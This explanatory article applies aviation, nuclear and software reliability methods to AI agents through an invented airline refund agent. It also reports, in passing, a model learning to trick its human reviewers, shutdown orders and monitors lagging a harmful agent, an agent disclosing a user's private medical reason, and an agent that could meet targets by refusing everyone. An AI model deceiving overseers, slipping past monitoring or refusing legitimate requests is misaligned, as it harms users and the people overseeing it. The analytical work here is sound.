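# Reliability engineering from aviation, nuclear power and software, applied to AI agents

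## Reliability engineering and language-model agents: the basic ideas

Reliability engineering is the study of how often systems fail, why they fail, and how to make failures rarer or less harmful. Aircraft makers, nuclear power operators and the companies behind large internet services each practise a version of it. They decide how much failure they can tolerate, look for ways a system could exceed that limit, test changes before releasing them, and investigate the failures that still happen. Companies now give AI agents tasks such as answering customers, editing databases and writing code. These agents also fail, sometimes in unfamiliar ways. Anyone who deploys an agent, or judges whether someone else should, can ask how much of the older practice still applies.

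### An agent at work

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small fragment at a time, picking each fragment according to probabilities it learned in training. On its own it cannot look up a booking or move money. An agent is a language model that uses tools over several steps to finish a task. The tools are software, such as a database search or a payment function. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which is a few lines in an agreed format that name the tool and give its inputs. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model. It gives the model its inputs, finds the tool calls in its output, runs them and adds the results to the text the model reads next.

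Take an airline that uses an agent to handle refund requests. The airline and its numbers are invented, and they stay the same from here on: 1,000 requests a day, an average refund of $200, and five tool calls for a typical request. A customer writes that the airline cancelled her flight and that she wants her money back. The scaffold puts together one long text from the airline's standing instructions (the prompt), a description of each tool, and her message. Then the work goes like this:

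1. The model writes a call to the booking tool with her reference number. The scaffold runs the search and adds the record: one passenger, $200 paid.
2. The model calls the flight-status tool. The result is "cancelled".
3. The model calls for the fare rules, which grant a full refund when the airline cancels.
4. The model calls the payment tool for $200 to the original card. The scaffold sends the order and adds the confirmation number.
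5. The model calls the email tool with a short message to the customer, then writes a closing note that contains no tool call, and the scaffold ends the loop.

No programmer wrote that sequence in advance. On another run, the model might read the fare rules first, or skip the flight-status check and rely on what the customer said. But the money moved only because the scaffold forwarded the order in step 4, and a programmer could have put a fixed rule there.

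### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers mostly give "fault", "error" and "failure" the separate meanings defined in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A fault is the cause of the trouble, typically a defect. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces. A failure is the event users see when the service departs from correct service.

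Suppose the airline's booking tool returns dates with the day first, and the agent's instructions do not mention this. The omission is a fault. It stays dormant for a flight on 25/04, because 25 cannot be a month. On 20 March, a customer asks to cancel a trip dated 03/04, meaning 3 April, and the model reads the date as 4 March. The agent's working text now wrongly places the flight sixteen days in the past, which is an error. If the agent then refuses the refund because the flight has already left, the refusal is a failure.

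In a year, 132 dates can be misread this way (those where the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month), so the fault will become active often. It will cause failures less often, because some fares are refundable either way, and sometimes a later tool result will spell out the month and the model will correct itself. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never reach the outside of a system. A tester can therefore watch a hundred clean runs of a system that has the fault.

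The chain also continues from one system to the next, because a component's failure is a fault for whatever depends on it. For example, a payment system that stops responding is an external fault for the agent, and a wrong refusal by the agent is a fault in the airline's accounts. The number of failures therefore depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. For the same week, the analyst will get three different counts for the model alone, the model with its scaffold, and the whole refund desk with its human clerks.

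Avižienis and colleagues define a failure as a departure from the system's function, meaning what it is supposed to do, rather than from its written specification. If the airline's refund policy omits passengers whose flight moved by nine hours, an agent that follows the policy exactly will refuse them refunds. These refusals are failures even though they comply with the specification, and the fault is in the specification itself. Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures under this definition can be "subjective and disputable", and that someone may have to judge whether one occurred.

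Reliability, availability and safety are different properties that people tend to confuse. Reliability is continuity of correct service, which engineers usually express as a probability of working for a given time or as a failure rate (failures per flight hour, per year or per task). Availability is readiness for correct service when someone wants it. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and their surroundings. A system can be safe without being useful. A grounded aircraft is one example, and another is an airline's refund agent that never pays the wrong person because it forwards every request to a clerk.

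A program can also do the wrong thing reliably, in the everyday sense of the word. For example, the refund agent might convert every foreign fare at last year's exchange rate, promptly and without crashing. Each wrong payment is a failure under the 2004 definitions, but a monitoring system that records only crashes and timeouts will record none of them.

Every real system fails sometimes, so Avižienis and colleagues call a system dependable if it avoids failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". Somebody has to decide what is acceptable, and most reliability engineering procedures start from that decision. They sort the methods for achieving dependability into four groups: preventing faults, tolerating faults so that they do not become failures, removing faults, and forecasting how many remain and what effects they will have.

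### Worn parts and flawed designs

A pump may fail because a bearing wears out, while another of the same make, installed the same day, runs for ten more years. Engineers call this a random hardware failure because the exact moment is unpredictable, although the average over many pumps is quite stable. A systematic failure comes from a design flaw and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Software doesn't physically wear out, so its failures are systematic. Even software ageing, in which a program gradually fills up its memory until it stops working, is caused by a mistake in the code.

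Most of the classical mathematics deals with worn parts, largely because worn parts supply the data. A manufacturer can run a thousand identical pumps until they break and write down the hours. If pumps fail at a constant rate λ, the probability that one of them survives for a time t is

R(t) = e^(−λt).

A pump that fails on average once per 100,000 hours has about a 99% chance of running for 1,000 hours without failing. If two pumps are installed where one is enough, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in that time is 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. An engineer can combine such figures for a few hundred components to estimate the reliability of a whole plant.

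The multiplication is valid only if the two pumps fail independently. That is often a fair assumption for worn bearings, but not for a design flaw, because the spare has the same flaw. Two computers running the same program on the same input, for example, will make the same mistake. Avižienis and colleagues therefore accept identical backups against physical faults but call for separately designed ones against design faults that recur consistently. They make an exception for elusive design faults, which depend on a rare combination of internal state and outside requests. Returning to an earlier state and retrying on an identical copy often works for these faults because the combination has passed.

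Software also has no population to sample from, because there is a single design that either contains a given flaw or doesn't. The probability of failure depends on how often real inputs trigger the flaw. A system's operational profile is the mix of inputs and conditions it meets in service, with their frequencies. A software failure rate therefore describes the program and its operational profile together. For example, the date fault above would never cause a failure at an airline that flew only on the last day of the month.

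Agent failures fit this division imperfectly, but they are best classed as systematic. The same refund request may succeed at ten o'clock and fail at eleven, which looks like random wear. But the cause lies in the model's training or its instructions, so every copy of the agent shares it and replacing a part won't fix it. Unlike other systematic failures, these don't necessarily recur under the same conditions, but the raised chance of failure does.

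### Three traditions

Aviation safety rules classify possible malfunctions by their worst effect, from a nuisance for the crew to the loss of the aircraft, and require the more serious ones to be rarer. A state authority must examine the evidence and certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. After an accident, the state where it happened is responsible for an investigation under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation. However, the airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), found that only 63% of the reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023 met the states' obligations. The safety record is still very good. The United Nations agency for civil aviation, ICAO, counted four fatal accidents on about 38 million scheduled flights in 2025, or 0.11 per million departures. IATA counted eight fatal accidents that year but fewer accidents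 overall (51 against ICAO's 85). The two bodies count different flights and events, so a failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing what was counted.

The nuclear industry could not learn in quite the same way, because it has far less operating experience. *Age Distribution*, a table from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), listed 417 power reactors in operation in July 2026, so the world adds roughly 400 reactor-years of experience annually. Severe accidents are too few to give a steady rate. The industry's older answer is defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection that are as independent of one another as possible. Radioactive material has to get past the fuel's metal cladding, the reactor vessel and the containment building before it reaches anyone. The IAEA extended its guidance on the principle to small modular reactors in 2024.

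The industry's other answer was to calculate the risk of accidents that had not happened yet. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the probability of a major reactor accident. As the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts, Rasmussen proposed to work through the possible chains of component failures with fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it) and to add up their probabilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the resulting *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975. It was the first probabilistic risk assessment of its kind, and it already had an appendix on failures that strike several components at once, for which simply multiplying the individual probabilities gives the wrong answer. Critics attacked the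 study fiercely, and the NRC disavowed its executive summary. By the NRC's own account, the major reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 then rescued the study's reputation. The method has since become part of how American regulators work. In their assessments for 2025, 90 of the country's 95 reactors were in the highest of five performance categories, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). These categories grade how plants perform under inspection, so they are a weaker guide to the chance of a meltdown than an accident rate would be, if there were one.

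Software operations is the youngest of the three traditions, and most companies deploying an agent will already follow its practices. It developed in the 2000s at large internet companies, above all Google, as site reliability engineering. Its practitioners assume that a service will fail and that it will change every week. They set a service target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding each month. For the refund agent, which handles about 30,000 requests a month, that would allow 30 failures. They release a new version in stages, to perhaps 1% of users at first, and withdraw it if the results get worse. After an outage they hold a blameless review, in which they ask what in the system let a reasonable person make the mistake, because they believe people who fear punishment will hide what they know. A failed web request usually does little harm, and the user can try again, so practitioners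 can work quickly and tolerate some failures. Their usual targets therefore don't show what failure rate is acceptable when a failure means paying a thief.

### Where agents strain the methods

The most obvious difficulty is that output varies. A model normally picks each fragment of text partly by chance, so two runs on the same request can take different routes and end differently. Operators can turn off most of this randomness, but small rounding differences in the hardware may still change a result. Flight software and reactor protection systems, by contrast, have to respond identically every time. Passing a test once shows only that an agent can succeed, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency across repeated runs separately from average accuracy.

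Agents also take on open-ended tasks. An autopilot reads a fixed set of instruments with known ranges, whereas the refund agent reads whatever customers type, in any language. A message may include attachments, misleading claims or several questions at once, and the agent can combine its tools in sequences no one has listed. Its operational profile is hard to write down and changes with the season and the news.

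The model's behaviour also has no complete written specification. The airline can specify its payment tool line by line, and it can write a refund policy. But the model computes its responses from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and no document sets out what the response to each possible input should be. Developers publish general principles for their models, which help, but an engineer cannot check a model against them clause by clause, as they can check flight software against its requirements. Deciding whether the agent failed will often take the kind of judgment that Avižienis and colleagues had in mind for disputed cases.

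Finally, the central component of an agent can change often. About half of the reactors in the IAEA table are at least 40 years old, and five have reached 57, so their operators have had decades to learn how they fail. A company that rents a language model may get a new version within months, whether or not it wanted one, and the new version can be better on average and still fail on requests that the old one handled. The refund agent handles about 365,000 requests in a year. If the airline changes models every six months, it has about 183,000 requests to learn from before each model is replaced.

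## Listing what can go wrong and deciding how often it may happen

The invented airline now gives its refund agent a bigger job. The agent can read bookings, change or cancel them, and pay refunds. It handles 2,000 requests a day, or 730,000 a year, and makes about 20 tool calls for each. These figures replace the earlier 1,000 requests and five tool calls, and every later calculation uses them. The average refund is still $200.

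Before the airline can decide how much failure to tolerate, it needs a list of hazards, which are system states that can lead to harm. An agent that has one customer's record open while it emails another customer is in a hazardous state, even if the email turns out to be harmless. Safety engineers have many methods for finding hazards. Three of them are enough to find most of an agent's hazards, and each finds different kinds.

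### Part by part, backwards from a harm, and command by command

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through a system one part at a time. For each part, the analyst writes down how it could fail, what would cause that, and what the effect would be. In the generic procedure in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025), the analyst then scores each failure mode for severity, for likelihood and for how hard it is to detect, and multiplies the three scores. A few lines for the refund agent might look like this, with invented scores from 1 to 10:

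| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Severity × likelihood × detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment tool | Times out after the money has gone | The agent tries again and pays twice | 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 |
| Booking tool | Returns a stranger's record for a mistyped reference | The agent emails one customer's itinerary to another | 9 × 1 × 4 = 36 |
| Model | Reads a non-refundable fare as refundable | The airline pays $200 it did not owe | 3 × 5 × 6 = 90 |

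The double payment and the leaked itinerary get the same score, and the misread fare outranks both. An analyst who sorts by score alone will therefore put a $200 mistake ahead of a privacy breach.

The model's row is hard to fill in, because its failure modes include any wrong text it could produce. Aviation has a smaller version of this problem with microchips. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts that engineers cannot practically list every fault inside a modern chip. They can instead analyse the chip's functions and make up for the lost detail with pessimistic assumptions, such as that every failure mode leads to the outcome they fear. The airline's analyst can likewise list the model's jobs (identify the customer, find the fare rule, choose the amount) and assume that the model will eventually write every tool call the scaffold would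 run.

A fault tree runs in the opposite direction, from a harm at the top down to its causes. The analyst joins the causes with AND if all of them must happen and with OR if any one is enough. Suppose the harm is that the agent cancels thousands of valid bookings. This happens if the agent writes a cancellation command with far too broad a search (for example, everyone flying on 3 April instead of one passenger) AND the scaffold's limit on cancellations per request fails. If the agent writes such a command once in 100,000 requests and the limit fails one time in 100, the harm occurs once in 10 million requests. Multiplying the rates is again valid only if the two events are independent. A careless update could cause both by removing the limit and garbling the tool's description, so the analyst adds it as a separate branch under an OR.

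Fault trees are good at showing where another barrier would help. But each tree starts with a harm at the top, and someone has to think of that harm first.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is meant for accidents in which every part may have worked as designed. The analyst draws the system as a hierarchy of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. She then takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. There are four possibilities, and the refund agent offers an example of each:

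- **The controller fails to give a command that is needed.** The agent doesn't pass a suspicious claim to a clerk.
- **It gives a command that causes harm.** The agent refunds a ticket that the customer has already used.
- **It gives a correct command too early, too late or in the wrong order.** A customer asks to move from Friday's flight to Saturday's. The agent cancels the Friday seat and then tries to book Saturday, but the last seat has just gone.
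- **It stops too soon or carries on too long.** A storm closes an airport, and the airline tells the agent to cancel the affected bookings. The airport reopens at noon, and the agent keeps working through the list.

In the Saturday example, both tools worked and both calls were part of what the customer had asked for, so an FMEA would have no broken part to list. STPA also covers the people above the agent, since a manager's order to stop is a command too and can arrive late. STPA doesn't produce a probability. An airline with limited time would probably do best to run STPA first, build fault trees for the two or three worst harms it finds, and use FMEA on the tools, where the parts have fairly definite ways of failing.

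### What analysts have found in language-model systems

Several groups applied these methods to language models in 2025 and 2026. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapted STPA to a small agent that resolves calendar clashes with three tools, which list events, update them and send email. In its example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why, although there is no attacker and every tool works correctly.

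In Doshi and colleagues' procedure, the analyst lists what each affected person values, turns each value into a possible loss, and looks for behaviour that could cause it. The user values privacy and the user's colleagues value prompt notice, so emails must leave out private reasons and every change must trigger an email. The researchers then rewrite such requirements as exact rules on tool calls, so that software outside the model can enforce them.

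The control structure above an agent can be hazardous too. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a coding agent in a generic AI company, which they pieced together from public documents. They used STPA instead of FMEA and fault trees, because the latter two trace harm to failed parts. One unsafe command they found was an order to shut the agent down, given after the harmful output. The order could be late because the approval procedure is slow or because the warning sat in a queue. This is quite plausible, since Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that reviews an agent's session after it has ended.

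Carlucci and colleagues also used a method for finding problems that arise from ordinary variation. With it, they identified a risk when a company installs a new model, because the agent's behaviour changes at once while the monitors are still tuned to the old model. They acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards, and that nobody has checked the hazards they found against operating data.

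The other STPA results are similar. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, concluded that the method can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes an agent that flags conversations for human screening and learns that flagging every use of a certain term, as instructed, would overwhelm the screeners with false alarms. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a language-model tool that itself performs safety analysis. The hazards include releasing a report with unresolved validation errors and failing to log a model call. Such tools are already in use. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model draft their candidate scenarios, and they warn that this can skew which ones are considered. These studies are fair evidence that STPA finds possible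 hazards worth checking, but they don't show what share of the real hazards it finds.

FMEA had a harder test when Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, revisited its FMEA of agents a year after publishing it. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, April 2025) listed 27 failure modes and warned that the list was not exhaustive. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which followed twelve months of testing deployed agents, added seven more. Some of these refine old entries, and others cover things the first list had no dedicated place for, such as agents that operate a computer through its screen. A careful team with access to many systems thus had to lengthen its list by about a quarter within a year.

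FMEA can also sort failures after they happen. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapted four severity classes from an American military standard (catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible) and applied them to 220 runs of an auditing agent on synthetic documents. Fixed rules sent 243 critical findings to human investigators and 10,210 marginal ones to automatic tracking, which left people with far fewer findings to review. However, sorting by severity helps only with failures that the monitors detect. In this study, the monitors could not tell documents with deliberately planted errors from clean ones, because flaws in the way the agent's parts fitted together hid the errors.

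Putting probabilities on the hazards is harder still. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, object that STPA and its relatives stop before they reach a risk estimate, and they propose a formula to supply one. It multiplies five factors, including the threat's frequency and severity, and divides by the effectiveness of the controls:

K = (probability of catastrophe without the controls) / (probability of catastrophe with them).

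Karim and colleagues simulated a warehouse robot over three-quarters of a second and got K = 1.527, which means the controls cut the chance of catastrophe by about a third. The final score, 2,563,283, has no unit, and they say such scores are only for comparison. An airline could use them to rank two designs, but not to decide whether either is good enough.

### How severity sets the target

The FAA puts numbers on aviation's rule that worse failures must be rarer. Each class of failure has an upper limit, as an average probability per flight hour:

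| Class | Typical effect | At most about |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The one in a billion looks like the result of some deep calculation, but the FAA gives its history, and it is quite rough. In the 1960s, British regulators who were working on Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated that a tenth of these came from the aircraft's systems, and concluded that a new aircraft should have fewer than one such accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every possible cause to check this was impractical. So they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic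 failure conditions and gave each of them a hundredth of the total:

(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) × (1/100) = 1/1,000,000,000.

The figure has lasted because aircraft designed under it have had a good record. The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure. A manufacturer that meets the figure still doesn't comply if experience shows that the condition can occur.

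Nuclear regulators use a coarser number. The American benchmark for core damage, meaning serious damage to the reactor's fuel, is one in 10,000 per reactor-year. If all 95 American reactors were exactly at the benchmark, the country would expect one such accident about every 105 years. Core damage need not harm the public if the containment building holds, and an NRC policy paper calls the benchmark a "subsidiary" goal. *RG 1.174*, the NRC's guide to judging changes at a plant, sets a benchmark ten times stricter for a large early release of radioactive material. Under the guide, the NRC will consider a change that adds less than one in a million to the yearly risk of core damage even if nobody has calculated the plant's total risk, but it would not normally consider one that adds more than one in 100,000. The guide calls these limits "intentionally blurry" to show that the NRC keeps some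 discretion.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets failure targets for protective functions, such as a controller that shuts a valve when the pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels. For a function that acts only on demand, the target is fewer than one failure in 10 demands at level 1 and fewer than one in 10,000 at level 4. For a function that works continuously, it is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours at level 1 and fewer than one in 100 million hours at level 4. Higher levels also require stricter development. For the refund agent, the standard would assign a level to the scaffold's cancellation limit, not to the model. In the fault tree above, that limit fails once in 100 times, so it would only reach level 1.

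### Three targets for the refund agent

The airline sets three targets:

- a wrong but correctable refund decision at most once in 200 requests, which allows 10 a day;
- one customer's data shown to another at most once in 100,000 requests, or about seven times a year;
- a mass cancellation of bookings at most once in 10 million requests, or about once in 14 years.

The airline could set such frequencies by making the expected loss from each kind of failure equal. A wrong refund costs about $200. Suppose the airline estimates that a data leak costs it $100,000 and a mass cancellation $10 million (both also invented). Each cost multiplied by its permitted frequency comes to $1 per request. The total expected loss is then $3 per request, or about $2.2 million a year. The airline can compare that sum with what its clerks cost and how often they make the same mistakes.

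Rabanser and colleagues use the same product, the probability of a violation times its severity, in their safety score for agents. But they keep that score out of their overall average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still look good. The airline using the refund agent might survive many $200 mistakes but not one $10 million mistake, so it has reason to be stricter about mass cancellations than the product alone would justify. The product also includes only the airline's losses. A customer hiding from a violent former partner could lose far more from a leaked itinerary than the airline would.

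The airline can't measure the agent against its targets until it defines what counts as a failure. *Inquesto Score* (2026), a test protocol for customer-service voice agents, is a useful model. It grades events from 1 (cosmetic) to 5 (critical), and a call fails if any event reaches 3. Talking over the caller once is a 2, and refusing service to a verified account holder is a 3. The protocol checks the record of tool calls before what the agent told the caller, so a refund that the agent promised but never issued does not count as a refund. The airline could adopt that rule. It could also count wrongful refusals along with wrongful payments, because an agent judged only on payments could meet the first target by refusing everyone.

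The rate also depends on whether it is measured per request or per tool call. With 20 tool calls per request, one mass cancellation in 10 million requests is one in 200 million tool calls. The airline would also be wise to adopt the FAA's rule about single failures, so that no single wrong tool call, however rare, can cancel thousands of bookings.

### Where the targets fit badly

Refund requests vary much more than flight hours. A failure rate per flight hour is also an average, since take-off and cruising carry different risks, but most flights go through the same phases. Suppose 1% of the airline's requests concern group bookings, and the agent gets 20% of these wrong but only 0.3% of the rest. Its overall error rate is then just under 0.5%, which meets the target of one in 200, even though one group request in five gets the wrong answer. Boston and colleagues also criticise average accuracy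 because it mostly reflects the frequent, easy cases.

Aviation has a partial remedy. When an aircraft's design has to cope with a condition such as flying in cloud, the FAA usually tells analysts to set the probability of that condition to 1, rather than average the risk over hours of clear sky as well. The airline could likewise apply its one-in-200 requirement separately to group bookings, requests in Portuguese and any other kind of request it knows to be hard, but not to kinds it hasn't thought of.

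It is also doubtful whether the model should be given a failure probability at all. The FAA intends its probabilities for contributors to a hazard that it calls "statistically controllable". For complex systems that nobody can test exhaustively, it accepts disciplined development, with more rigour where the effects would be worse. It also says that assigning probabilities to crew errors is not feasible. An agent has more in common with software and crews than with a worn pump. The airline can count wrong refunds, as it would for clerks, when there are 10 a day, but it will have no cases to count for an event that should happen once in 14 years.

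The refund agent has a short list of tools, but a general-purpose agent that can browse the web, write code and send messages does not, and the harm it can do depends on what its users ask for. Doshi and colleagues restrict their method to narrow agents because it is difficult to state precise safety requirements for an agent with a wide scope. The NRC has the same problem on a smaller scale and treats incompleteness as a separate kind of uncertainty. It responds with defence in depth, which is meant partly to protect against failures that no analysis includes. That approach seems right for agents too. Listing possible failures is still worthwhile, but adding up their risks does not give the total risk, because some failures may be missing from the list.

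When deciding what risk to tolerate, Concorde's regulators could start from a known accident rate. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that there was little data on real failures of agent systems, and Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their hazards because estimates from public information would give a false impression of precision. FMEA tables for AI show the same difficulty. One example in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) is a model that learns in training to trick its human reviewers. The entry for how often this occurs is "Low but non-zero", whereas a pump maker would enter a rate.

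AI developers have published thresholds for severity, but these concern disasters. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI sorts models into tiers by what they can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without help. It decides whether a model has reached a tier partly by a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it reviews the tiers and adds safety margins. The framework gives no maximum probability for the 50 deaths, unlike the FAA's table, which lists probabilities alongside severities. The framework also doesn't help the airline, which would lose $146 million, far below the threshold, if the agent wrongly paid every request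 it received for a year.

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), by Rabanser and colleagues, argues that the reliability requirement should depend on how much an agent does alone. An assistant that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may still be useful if a person approves its work, but the same record may be unacceptable in an autonomous agent whose output is final. Where failures could endanger the public or critical infrastructure, the researchers expect autonomous agents to need success rates between 99.9% and 99.999%. In March 2026, they judged that no agent came close.

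The principle is sound. If a clerk checked every refund and caught nine in ten of the wrong ones, the agent could be wrong once in 20 requests and the airline would still meet its target of one in 200. Clerks may not catch that many, though. The range of percentages is less convincing. The Princeton researchers don't derive it, and a single success rate doesn't show the differences in severity that they want to measure. The refund agent acts alone for all three targets, yet it needs to avoid wrong refunds 99.5% of the time, data leaks 99.999% of the time and mass cancellations 99.99999% of the time.

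## Measuring how an agent performs across repeated and altered runs

To check its target of one wrong refund decision in 200 requests, the airline would probably start by running the agent on past requests and counting the correct decisions. If the agent gets 90% right, it misses the target by a wide margin. That score could come from a predictable agent, which fails on the same tenth of the requests every time, such as all the fares in a foreign currency, and always succeeds on the rest, or from an erratic agent, which has a 10% chance of failing on any request.

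At 2,000 requests a day, each agent makes about 200 mistakes. The predictable agent's mistakes are on foreign-currency fares, so the airline can send those requests to a clerk. The erratic agent's mistakes follow no such pattern, so the airline can't pick out the requests to send, though a second attempt will usually succeed. The erratic agent also gives different answers to customers with identical claims, which would be hard to defend in court. To tell which of the two agents it has, the airline needs to run each test request more than once.

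The usual measure for repeated runs is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then for one task

pass^k = p^k.

For the erratic agent, pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 0.43. If eight passengers from one cancelled flight submit the same claim, the agent has a 57% chance of getting at least one of them wrong. Over a test set, pass^k is the average of p^k across the tasks. The predictable agent's pass^8 is still 0.90, because it succeeds every time on nine tenths of its tasks. Any other agent with a 90% average has a pass^8 between 0.43 and 0.90.

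A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With eight attempts, the erratic agent scores above 99.99%. The measure is useful to a programmer who can test eight candidate programs and keep one that works, but not to the airline, which can't pay eight refunds and then choose the correct one.

### Twelve measurements

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measured four qualities that standards in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control all require: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They split these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, with 1 the best. The ranges below come from the study's online dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

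| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Range over 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of one task all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Actions | Whether runs use the same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Order | Whether runs take the actions in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Whether cost and time stay steady | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
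| | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats and tool interfaces change | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Rephrasing | Accuracy kept when the request has new wording | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | Average squared gap between confidence and result, taken from 1 | 0.43–0.84 |
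| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no rule broken | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are | 0.39–0.88 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026. Rabanser and colleagues tested them on two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. In tau-bench, which is close to the refund agent's job, the agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes bookings or pays refunds. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. The researchers used 26 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

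Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could, so much of the remaining variation came from rounding and server load. For the altered runs, they had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write five new versions of each request, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They also used software to make tool calls fail with probability 0.2, mostly through timeouts and server errors. Finally, they renamed data fields and changed date formats, the kind of change that would expose the airline's day-first date fault.

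Outcome consistency has a simple formula. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the task scores

(2p − 1)².

Each task's score is (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, as do five failures, while four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. With many runs, the predictable agent, which always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, would score 1.00. The erratic agent, which succeeds 90% of the time on every task, would score 0.64. With only five runs per task, scores come out somewhat high. An agent that succeeded half the time on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

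This formula comes from the June 2026 version of the study. An earlier preprint used an estimate of variance that was too large for pass-or-fail results, so every task with mixed results scored zero, even one with four successes in five runs. Consistency figures from that preprint are therefore too low.

### How the models did

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Across the 15 agents, it ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in capability brought only small gains in reliability. The gains were moderate on tau-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

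Reliability does lag behind accuracy, but part of this gap comes from the scale. An agent that fails five tasks in six already scores 0.69 for reliability, so that score has little room to rise. The worst agent's reliability score is 0.31 short of perfect and the best agent's is 0.13 short, less than half as much. The share of failed tasks falls from 83% for the least accurate agent to 20% for the most accurate, about a quarter as much.

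The agents coped well with broken tools, and eight of the 15 scored a full 1.00. But the test was milder than "probability 0.2" sounds. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail, which happens in

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

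of calls, or about one in 50. The result is good evidence that agents can handle an occasional timeout, and weaker evidence about a bad day at the data centre.

Rewording the request hurt performance more, and the most sensitive agent lost about a quarter of its accuracy. An agent gets an error message after a timeout, but no warning when it misreads a request. Most of the newer models handled rewording well on tau-bench, where there are few valid sequences of tool calls, but several did much worse on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can lead to a different web search and then a different answer. The tau-bench result is fairly encouraging for the refund agent, which also has few tools. The testing company Artificial Analysis uses a related check, AA-Symmetry, to see whether a model's decision stays the same when the options are reordered or reworded. The airline could run a similar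 check by submitting the same claim in several phrasings and comparing the decisions.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task and therefore varies more between runs. The formula may also explain part of this, because it gives a high score to an agent that fails every time. On the dashboard, the four most accurate agents have the four highest outcome consistency scores, and the least accurate agent comes fifth, with 0.80. The lowest score, 0.55, belongs to an agent that is right about half the time. An airline that chooses an agent for its consistency should therefore check its accuracy as well.

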